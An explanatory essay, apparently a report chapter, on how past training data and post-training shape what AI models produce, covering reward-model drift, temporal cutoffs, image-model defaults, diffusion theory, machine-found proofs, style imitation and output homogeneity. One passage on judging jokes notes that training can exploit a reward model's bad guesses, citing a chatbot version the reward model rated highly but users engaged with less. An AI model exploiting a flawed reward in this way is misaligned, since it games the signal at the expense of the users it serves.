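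Style can therefore affect performance even when the subject is familiar. However, Claude's idea of nineteenth-century prose may differ from how people wrote then, and choosing a continuation is easier than writing one. The experiment shows that modern models struggle with an old style that is rare in their data. This makes it plausible that they would also struggle with next year's slang, but the experiment didn't test that.

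Post-training can change a model's style even when pretraining had a strict cutoff. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and Claude's preferences led an early version of talkie to write in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites but hardly typical of 1930. Conversely, training a new model with an old reward model could pull its style back towards what people liked when they made the comparisons used to train the reward model.

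### Can a reward model's taste go out of date?

Meta collected new comparisons for its social chatbot every month or so and tested each reward model on the batches before and after its own. The table gives Nie and colleagues' results for annotators' own conversations with the chatbot. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model chose the same reply as the annotator, so guessing would score 50.

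| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| 18 October 2024 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| 18 November 2024 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| 29 December 2024 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

The reward models were right only 50.0–54.6% of the time on later batches. Their accuracy was slightly higher when annotators read finished conversations, at 55.5–61.9%, but still well below the 72–74% the models achieved on their own newest batch.

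The pattern doesn't fit a monthly change in people's taste very well. A gradual change should have produced a gradual decline, but the September model had already fallen almost to chance by mid-October and was no worse by the end of December. The newest reward model also did as well on the September conversations as the original one. If annotators had started to prefer what they used to reject, learning their new choices should have made that model worse at predicting the old ones.

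A change in the material seems more likely. Meta released new versions of the chatbot between batches, so annotators were comparing different kinds of replies in different conversations. A reward model trained on the September chatbot's jokes might not be able to judge the October chatbot's. Nie and colleagues suggest a shift in the data or the difficulty of live conversation. The annotators were also trained staff who followed largely consistent guidelines, so their choices might not have changed even if users' taste had.

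A similar limitation applies to Meta's test, in which recent prompts raised engagement more than older ones. Each prompt came from a real conversation and included the chatbot's earlier replies, so recent prompts reflected both what users wanted lately and how the chatbot currently wrote. The researchers attribute the gain to training the model on situations close to those it now produces.

To isolate a change in taste, Meta would have to show the same pairs of replies to similar people a year apart, count the choices that changed, and subtract the number that change when people repeat the task after a week. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to assume that reward models need regular updates, but not that audiences' taste changes as fast as one might infer from this table.

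### Dates, documents and further training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model the date. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, a line in the system prompt changed the year a model stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed its implied current year in only 1.7%. A model can therefore give the correct year when asked and still write as if it were an earlier year.

Where the date appears also matters. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and had twelve models answer without reasoning first. Ten of them still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. When the date was in the question and the models could reason, seven out of eight never gave only the old province. Reasoning probably explains some of the difference. Still, for most models the same date worked better in the question than in the system prompt, and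 few people think to include a date when they ask about their own address.

Web search can supply the missing facts, but models don't always use them properly. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the reform and one from after, much as a search might. Small models that had no prior knowledge of the reform still gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. The figure was 0–5% for five models with prior knowledge, but those models also differed in size or came from other companies. Search may therefore work less well for models that lack the newer facts.

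The model also has to detect when a question needs a search. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. It answered using older, less protective US thresholds and didn't mention that the EU had set its limit at 15 in February 2024. Nothing in the question indicated that the answer had recently changed.

Further training affects more of a model's behaviour. In OLMo 2, an open model, the second of two pretraining stages moved the implied current year from 2021 to 2023 in the small version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Fine-tuning on examples with altered dates was much less effective, producing the intended year in only one of eight models. New training can also damage older knowledge, which is one reason companies don't do it more often.

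Adding the December comparisons to the training data of Meta's reward model raised its accuracy on that batch from 54.6% to 66.9%, with almost no loss on earlier batches. But Meta first had to wait for annotators to hold the new conversations. Frequent retraining can shorten this delay, though a model still can't learn from responses that nobody has given yet.

### A joke from after the cutoff

Suppose a few months after a model's cutoff, people start posting fake lost-property notices from a commuter train. Each lists two ordinary objects and then something nobody could hand in. They call the jokes "8.14s", after the train in the first one.

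Suppose someone asks a model for an "8.14", a format newer than its training data, without explaining what it is. A cautious model would ask, while a less cautious one might guess and write a joke about being late for a quarter past eight. The model has probably read many lost-property notices and jokes about commuters, but nothing in its training data connects them to the name. The result would be much the same for an old format that hardly ever appears in the training data. Rewarding good 8.14s during training wouldn't help much either, because the model would almost never produce one to reward.

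Once the user describes the format, the model can write "Found on the 8.14: one scarf, one lunchbox, all hope of a pay rise." This follows the rules, and someone who had never seen an 8.14 might enjoy it. Regular readers would notice that something was missing. In the real ones, the last item always belongs to a man called Martin, whom the user forgot to mention.

From twenty examples in the prompt, the model can learn to include Martin and write "one umbrella, half a sandwich, Martin's dignity". It can also copy the usual length and the deadpan tone, which are hard to describe. But it could easily miss a less common feature. If one joke in twenty includes a reply from Martin, the chance that twenty randomly chosen examples contain no replies is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

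The closest real experiment tested a much harder task. Levine and colleagues showed talkie several short programs in Python, a programming language invented about sixty years after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. An 8.14 is much less of a departure from the training data, since a modern model's data already covers trains, lists and embarrassment. Even so, talkie's results suggest that twenty examples are more likely to yield another of the same kind than a clever new twist.

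The examples also show only what was popular when somebody collected them. By the time the model has learned about Martin, people may be tired of him. If a company generated a hundred 8.14s and used a reward model trained before the format existed to choose the best, it might well discard the ones readers would like most. Showing a few of the hundred to current readers would be a better test.

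## How closely does past content limit what a model can make?

People often claim that a generative model can only recombine its training data. This must be true if the pieces are small enough, since every English novel recombines the same 26 letters. The claim is only interesting if the person making it specifies how large the pieces are and what nobody could build from them.

Copying is the simplest case, as when a model asked for an 8.14 joke repeats a real one word for word. A combination joins known parts in a way nobody has before, such as a lost-property notice from a submarine. Work of a new kind needs an idea or technique that the data doesn't contain. Some combinations can also count as new kinds of work. The first 8.14 joke combined lost-property notices with commuter jokes, but its readers would have called it a new format.

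Current models combine known parts easily, though many default to the most common arrangement. They have gone furthest beyond their data in mathematics, where a program can check the result.

### Common things and rare ones

Models handle a subject better when it appears more often in their training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this in an earlier generation of models. They took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "abbey", from 27 standard tests. For each concept, they counted the training examples where the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and 24 image generators.

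The relationship was roughly logarithmic:

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

Every tenfold increase in examples added about the same amount to the score. If going from 100 pictures of bassoons to 1,000 adds five points, the next five points take 9,000 more pictures, and the five after that take 90,000 more. Most concepts were rare, so most would have needed many more examples to score well.

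Common things may also be easier to recognise or draw, which would produce a similar pattern. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation by removing the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests, and the trend remained. The image generators were scored mainly by an automatic rating of how attractive their pictures looked, though the researchers report similar trends for how well the pictures matched the prompt. The generators included DALL·E Mini and early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the exact figures are out of date.

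### Clocks at ten past ten

A count of concepts can miss a rare arrangement of a common object. The web has plenty of pictures of clocks, but advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, and image models became known for drawing that time whatever the user requested. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, cites an experiment in which setting a watch to 10:10 made people feel more positive about it. The models probably learned to draw this time from adverts, where it was chosen for its appeal.

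Many image models still draw clocks at 10:10 by default. On 7 October 2026 Cazzaniga prompted 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. He then asked the 20 most current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| Request to the current models | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
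|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words with a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Results varied widely between models. Two models that the platform lists as GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 when given only text. With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine of its pictures right, so it was able to draw the hands in other positions. In an earlier pilot, some models printed the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10.

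These figures come from only nine pictures per model for each type of request, but Cazzaniga got similar results when he repeated the test for 12 of the models on a second platform, with twice as many pictures. AI models read the clocks, and two of them agreed on 96% of the dials in the main test, but nobody has yet checked a sample of those by eye. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) supports the main finding, reporting that 10:10 was the most common time for four generators, at 26–48% of readable clocks, although the requested times varied.

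Similarly, image models would draw a wine glass half full even when the user insisted on a full one. People rarely fill wine glasses to the brim, so photographs of full ones are presumably scarce. Some 2026 models have reportedly drawn a full one in demonstrations, but without a failure rate it is hard to tell how common the problem still is.

At least for clocks, past content gave models a strong default, but the best current models can override it. Cazzaniga's test can't show whether this is due to more varied training pictures, rewards for following instructions, or something else.

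### Why a diffusion model doesn't just copy

The theory of diffusion models starts from the opposite puzzle, which is why they produce anything new at all. If such a model learned to remove noise perfectly, its best estimate of the original picture would be a weighted average of the training pictures:

best estimate = Σ wᵢ · pictureᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture i, after adjusting for brightness, and σ is the amount of noise.

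To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and moves towards its best estimate in small steps as the noise level σ falls. Suppose two training pictures are at squared distances of 10 and 12 from the current image. When σ² is 1, the nearer one has 2.7 times the weight of the other. When σ² is 0.1, it has about 22,000 times the weight. Each step towards the nearer picture also reduces the distance to it, which increases its weight, so the process ends at a single training picture.

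A model that fully achieved its training goal could therefore only copy, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Some trained models reproduce training pictures, but most of their output is new, so something must keep them from fully achieving the goal. Kamb and Ganguli identify two restrictions in convolutional networks, a common design for image models. The first is locality, which means the network adjusts each pixel using only a small window of pixels around it. The second is equivariance, which means the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

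Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training pictures. Locality alone would let each window move towards whichever training picture fits it best, so the top of an image could come from one photograph and the bottom from another, but each piece would have to keep its original position. Together, the two restrictions let a piece from anywhere in any training picture end up anywhere in the new one. The model then produces a mosaic of small patches that fit with their neighbours, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

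Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. With windows three pixels wide, the network can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. Stripes two pixels wide follow this rule, even though neither training picture contains any stripes or edges. A mosaic can therefore have features that no training picture has.

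To test the theory, the researchers trained small networks on handwritten digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They gave the theory and each network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. After they matched the theory's window size to the network's, the theory typically accounted for 94–96% of the variation with the best network for each dataset. The theory also reproduced a familiar fault, trousers with three legs. In the final steps each window is less than about five pixels wide, so the network draws one leg without information about how many others there are.

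Many larger image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. On one small network with attention, the theory accounted for 77% of the variation, while a theory of pure copying accounted for 48%. Patches are therefore still part of the explanation, but the theory doesn't yet explain how attention turns them into coherent objects.

### Proofs that nobody had written

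Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward can take a model further from its training data. The developer supplies a problem and a program that checks each attempt, but doesn't have to supply a solution. Training then makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely.

The model still has to find a solution before training can reward it, which is why practice on easier problems helps. If a proof needs ten steps and the model has a 10% chance of choosing a suitable one each time, it will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that chance to 50%, it will succeed about once in a thousand. The starting model could in principle have produced the proof, but training has made it likely enough to find.

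For mathematical proofs, the checker is often Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only arguments that pass the check are kept. Models began to solve well-known open problems in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the first such solution to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

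Outsiders have checked some of the later results more thoroughly than others. OpenAI published its first major proof, about the equations of fluid flow, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describe the checks on that proof and on three more that OpenAI announced in October. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

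| Result | What outsiders have confirmed | What they had not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, 8 September | A formal proof in Lean, which Anders Hansen of Cambridge believes solves the problem | The written paper, which Hansen's team found doesn't match the Lean code |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI, 26 October | No reported confirmation | Both arguments, which OpenAI has released for experts to study |
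| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI, 26 October | Five external physicists convened by OpenAI judged that the Lean proof addresses the right problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released |
| Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | Several independent checks of the statement and the Lean proof | A complete human explanation of why it works |
| Stronger Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | No reported confirmation | The proof, including a numerical certificate it depends on, which they had yet to release |

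The Riemann proof has had the most thorough public checking, although it is about 17 million lines long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, certified it a day after its release. Volunteers had run several proof checkers and confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files passed and the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

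The proof is certainly new, but it may rely on existing kinds of mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese summary of Alpöge's announcement, the proof combines several existing methods. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the Lean statement, which refers to "new ideas in this proof". Mathematicians will need time to decide how new those ideas are.

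OpenAI's Yang–Mills result, about a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, builds more clearly on earlier work, using techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. The second half of the problem is still open, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off" because it has no comparable earlier work to build on. If he is right, past content still affects which problems models solve first. But a model that can only recombine past work may find a combination that people missed for decades.

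These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because a model also draws on what it learned in pretraining and can make many attempts at a problem without further training. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis himself, and Claude then supplied key steps that he says he doesn't fully understand.

### Checking a proof and judging a joke

The proof checker Lean applies the same rules to unfamiliar and conventional proofs, whereas developers fit a reward model for jokes to people's past reactions. Its score for a new kind of joke is therefore a guess based on older kinds, and training can exploit bad guesses. The reward model for Meta's chatbot predicted a large improvement in version 12, but users chatted less with that version.

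These guesses don't have to favour the familiar. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of small open models at each stage of post-training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of them. The models' own stories became more predictable, but when the models acted as judges, their preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point, with an upper bound of about five. Post-training made them more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first. The judges were language models asked for an opinion, so a reward model fitted to clicks could behave differently.

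Checkable rewards also leave out much of what people value. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that anyone will learn from it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was "super excited" about the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He also said that nobody yet fully understands it. A developer who wanted more illuminating proofs would have to ask mathematicians which ones they found illuminating, so the reward would again depend on taste.

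Live audience feedback weakens the contrast, because people can react to a joke unlike any in the reward model's data. In Lee and colleagues' email test, the ranking model placed the eventual winner 19th, but it won on recipients' responses. A company could train on such reactions, generate and test new variations, and gradually move away from its original data.

But testing drafts on audiences is slow and expensive. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is a hit of a new kind. Showing 10,000 drafts to 30,000 people each would take 300 million views, whereas HeadTopics reports that one checker checked the entire Riemann proof in just over three minutes. Companies therefore have good reason to use a reward model to choose which drafts to show the public, even at the risk of losing the hit. An audience's verdict can also change from one month to the next, unlike the validity of a proof.

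### Fifty authors to imitate

Literary writing has to be judged by readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

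The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They trained that author's copy to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They left the original passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data, so the copy couldn't reproduce them from memory.

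The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
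| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. The ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' judgments of style is the odds for the AI passages, 74 to 26, divided by the odds for the human ones, 26 to 74. The percentages for the prompted models follow from the reported ratios in the same way.

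Fine-tuning the models changed the trained writers' preference from human to AI text. Part of the shift could come from comparing different sets of authors and models, but the improvement also appeared for individual authors, with a median gain of 34 points for style and 13 for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. When they learned that they had preferred AI text, many argued that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it.

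The researchers checked for verbatim repetition and found little overlap in wording with the originals, so the fine-tuned models did not win by copying whole passages. But the result depends on only 30 short AI texts, one from each model, and each followed an outline taken from something the author had already written. General readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

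### The data or the post-training?

Missing data probably doesn't explain the prompted models' poor results. They had 20 passages by the author in the prompt and had probably learned from many of the books during pretraining. Imitations also weren't better for authors with more text for fine-tuning, though they might have been if the models had mainly needed more examples.

The default habits of chatbots are a more likely explanation. An AI-text detector identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable AI text was and how much the trained writers disliked it. After fine-tuning, their contribution was too small to distinguish from zero.

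*Narrative Flattening* (2026) also found that post-training reduced the variety of themes, emotions and styles in models' fiction. Models with only pretraining wrote stories with stronger emotion than human stories, but post-training made the emotion weaker than in human stories, and by a wider margin. It also moved the writing away from fiction in *The New Yorker* and towards more ordinary stories. The paper can't identify the cause, but suggests that annotators may reward conventional continuations, or that the style of practical answers may spread into fiction. Raters' general preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, could have a similar effect.

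Fine-tuning on an author's books both changes a model's habits and gives it more of the author's work, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Researchers could fine-tune a model on good prose by other people and give it the same 20 passages. If trained writers liked the results as much as those from models trained on the author's own books, the default habits would be the problem. If they liked only the results from models trained on the author's books, the extra examples must have mattered.

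For now, default post-training looks like the larger obstacle to imitating an established author. A voice that no author has used yet is a harder test, because there would be no existing work in that voice to train on.

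## Why do different models give similar answers?

Chatbots from different companies often give much the same answer to a question that has thousands of good ones. The most likely explanation is that models learn from overlapping text, so their most probable answers start out similar, and post-training then makes each model give its most probable answer more often. It is harder to judge how alike the answers are, because the usual measure gives a fairly high score to almost any two answers to the same question.

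### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had put to GPT-4, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each question 50 times.

To compare answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Randomly paired answers, nearly all of them to different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

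A model can repeat itself without resembling other models. One chatbot might always compare time to a river, while another always compares it to a thief. Both have mode collapse, meaning their outputs have narrowed to a few typical answers, but a person who tries both will still get two ideas. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured repetition within a model and similarity between models separately.

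Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with a version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3's description of an iPhone case also shared several phrases with GPT-4o's. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but models from one company probably share a lot of training data.

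In the paper's most famous example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How alike are they?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the claim that the models' time metaphors fall into two groups. They had a language model read 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the original models and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, a river appeared in 80.5%. The models therefore had one strong favourite and many rare alternatives. That is at least as repetitive as having two favourites, but the models can already produce alternatives, which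 a different prompt could bring out. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes the weaker claim that the plot has two "visually prominent regions".

Time was also a convenient choice of subject, because answers about it were among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, food and the internet.

More generally, they object to the baseline. Two answers to the same question share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, the median similarity was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8. The models do repeat ideas, but a score of 0.8 is much less remarkable than a comparison with unrelated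 answers suggests.

Neither group knows how varied people's answers would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a thousand people asked for a metaphor for time might well make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The result also depends on whether one compares meaning or wording. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, from vocabulary to the use of lists. They put the measures on a common scale:

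N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where each D is an average difference between two answers: random pairs from the whole collection, answers to one question by different models, or answers to one question by the same model. If N is 1, switching models adds no variety. If N is 0, two models' answers to one question differ as much as random pairs do.

The models gave similar answers in different words, and each had its own habits, such as how it ended its answers. N was 0.905 for embeddings but only 0.341 for BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, and 0.101 for the way answers ended.

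Among 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026, newer models repeated themselves more, with variety within a model falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21. A sentence-by-sentence comparison found that different models' content had moved 9.6% further apart, although the distance between their embeddings fell by 10.0%. The sentence-based measure agreed better with human judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing, with a correlation of 0.606 compared with 0.417 for embeddings. The newer models also differed in size and design, so Qiu and colleagues can't say what caused either trend.

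### Four possible causes

Models might give similar answers because they learned from the same web pages, were trained on answers from the same older models, or had post-training that rewarded the same kind of answer. The software that picks each token might also choose the most likely ones too often. Jiang and colleagues could not choose between these explanations, since most companies keep their training data secret. Comparing copies of an open model saved before and after post-training helps to separate the explanations.

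The software that picks each token is the easiest part to examine. It draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and excluded only the least likely tokens. They also tried a temperature of 2 with a filter called min-p, which is meant to increase variety without producing nonsense. That test produced the figure of 61.2% above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that min-p increases variety at all, so its failure doesn't rule out that other settings could.

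Better evidence comes from holding the settings constant and changing the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both to the same prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos and colleagues then studied three versions of OLMo 3, all built on the same pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. The 15 tasks ranged from arithmetic to fiction, and each version answered every prompt 16 times.

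Two of the versions were first trained to imitate sample answers, then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. RL-Zero went through only the reinforcement learning stage. The table gives the change in variety at each stage, measured with embeddings, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

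| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's large drop in variety came from copying about 2.3 million worked answers by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think and regained some of the lost variety by imitating answers from a wider range of sources. Copying other models can therefore cause a lot of repetition, depending on the range of answers copied. Two companies that copy the same model could also end up with models that favour the same answers, but this study followed a single family of models, so it can't show how often that happens.

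*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate examples can make its output either less varied or more varied than those examples, depending on the model and the data.

Preference training has the most direct link to similarity between models. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, which was built on a different pretrained model, Llama 3.1. The average embedding distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after imitation training to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Sentence-level content and wording also became more similar during DPO, but the models' use of headings and stock openings diverged over the same training stages. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar preference data could explain some of the convergence, and the result may not hold for models from rival companies.

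The role of pretraining is harder to test, because a model with only pretraining doesn't reliably follow a request for a metaphor. Qiu and colleagues had to show such models sample answers first, so they didn't treat the models' scores as directly comparable. Pretrained models give clearly more varied answers, which counts against the idea that shared web pages alone make chatbots repetitive, though those pages probably determine which answer each chatbot repeats.

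### From a taste for the typical to mode collapse

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a theory of how preference training narrows a model. If raters have a typicality bias towards familiar text, the reward for an answer includes a bonus for being predictable:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x)

Here q is the real quality of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model's probability for that answer, and α is the strength of the bias. Under the usual KL-penalised objective, the best model multiplies each old probability by e^(r/β). Inserting the biased reward gives

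π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(q/β) · e^((α/β) · ln π_ref(y | x))

The last factor is just π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q/β)

When two answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels and only the power remains. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which increases the lead of whichever answer was already more common.

Suppose a reference model compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a weaver 40% of the time, and the two answers are equally good. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and the split becomes roughly 92:8. Without typicality bias, the split would stay at 60:40. A weaker KL penalty means a smaller β, which raises the power and narrows the answers further.

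Typicality bias makes two models more alike only if they already share a favourite, as they may well do after learning from similar web pages. Suppose a second model prefers the river by 55:45. Before training, the two models' answers would match 51% of the time. After the same training, the second model's split is 77:23, and the answers match 73% of the time. If the second model had instead preferred the weaver by 55:45, the matches would have fallen from 49% to 27%.

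Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and checked whether people rated the more predictable one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured predictability and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, both ± 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17–19 percentage points as it went from unusually unpredictable to unusually predictable for that dataset. In four other comparisons of preference data, the preferred answer was the more predictable one 54–62% of the time, though in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

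The bias looks real, but these values of α can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the log-probability of a whole answer. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1 the power would then be about 1.06, not 6.7, and a 60:40 split would barely change. Long answers usually differ in probability by far more than 60:40, so the bias could still matter, though its size in a real chatbot is unknown.

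Two correct answers can also differ in quality. If clear writing is more predictable than muddled writing, some of the apparent bias toward predictable answers is a sound preference for clarity.

The formula also applies to exact wordings rather than ideas. Suppose the river's 60% is spread evenly over 100 wordings and the weaver's 40% over 10. Each weaver sentence is then more probable than any river sentence, and a power of 6 would give the weaver nearly all of the probability. The theory therefore predicts that a model's answers will become less varied, but not necessarily that they will converge on its most common idea.

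### Reward models and tied answers

A reward model can also wrongly favour one of two equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to 50 of their questions, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. They compared the average judgments with scores from six leading reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched human opinion less closely when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

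Some of that drop is unavoidable, because answers of nearly equal quality leave little difference to predict. But even a small scoring error matters in training. If people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one 0.2 higher, then at β = 0.1 a 50:50 split becomes 88:12. Different companies' chatbots would become more alike if their reward models made the same mistake, and less alike if the mistakes differed.

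### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response, but for this request that response is a varied list. A user who wants something stranger can ask for answers with probabilities below 10%.

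In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6–2.1 times as much variety, measured by embeddings, as asking for one answer at a time. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

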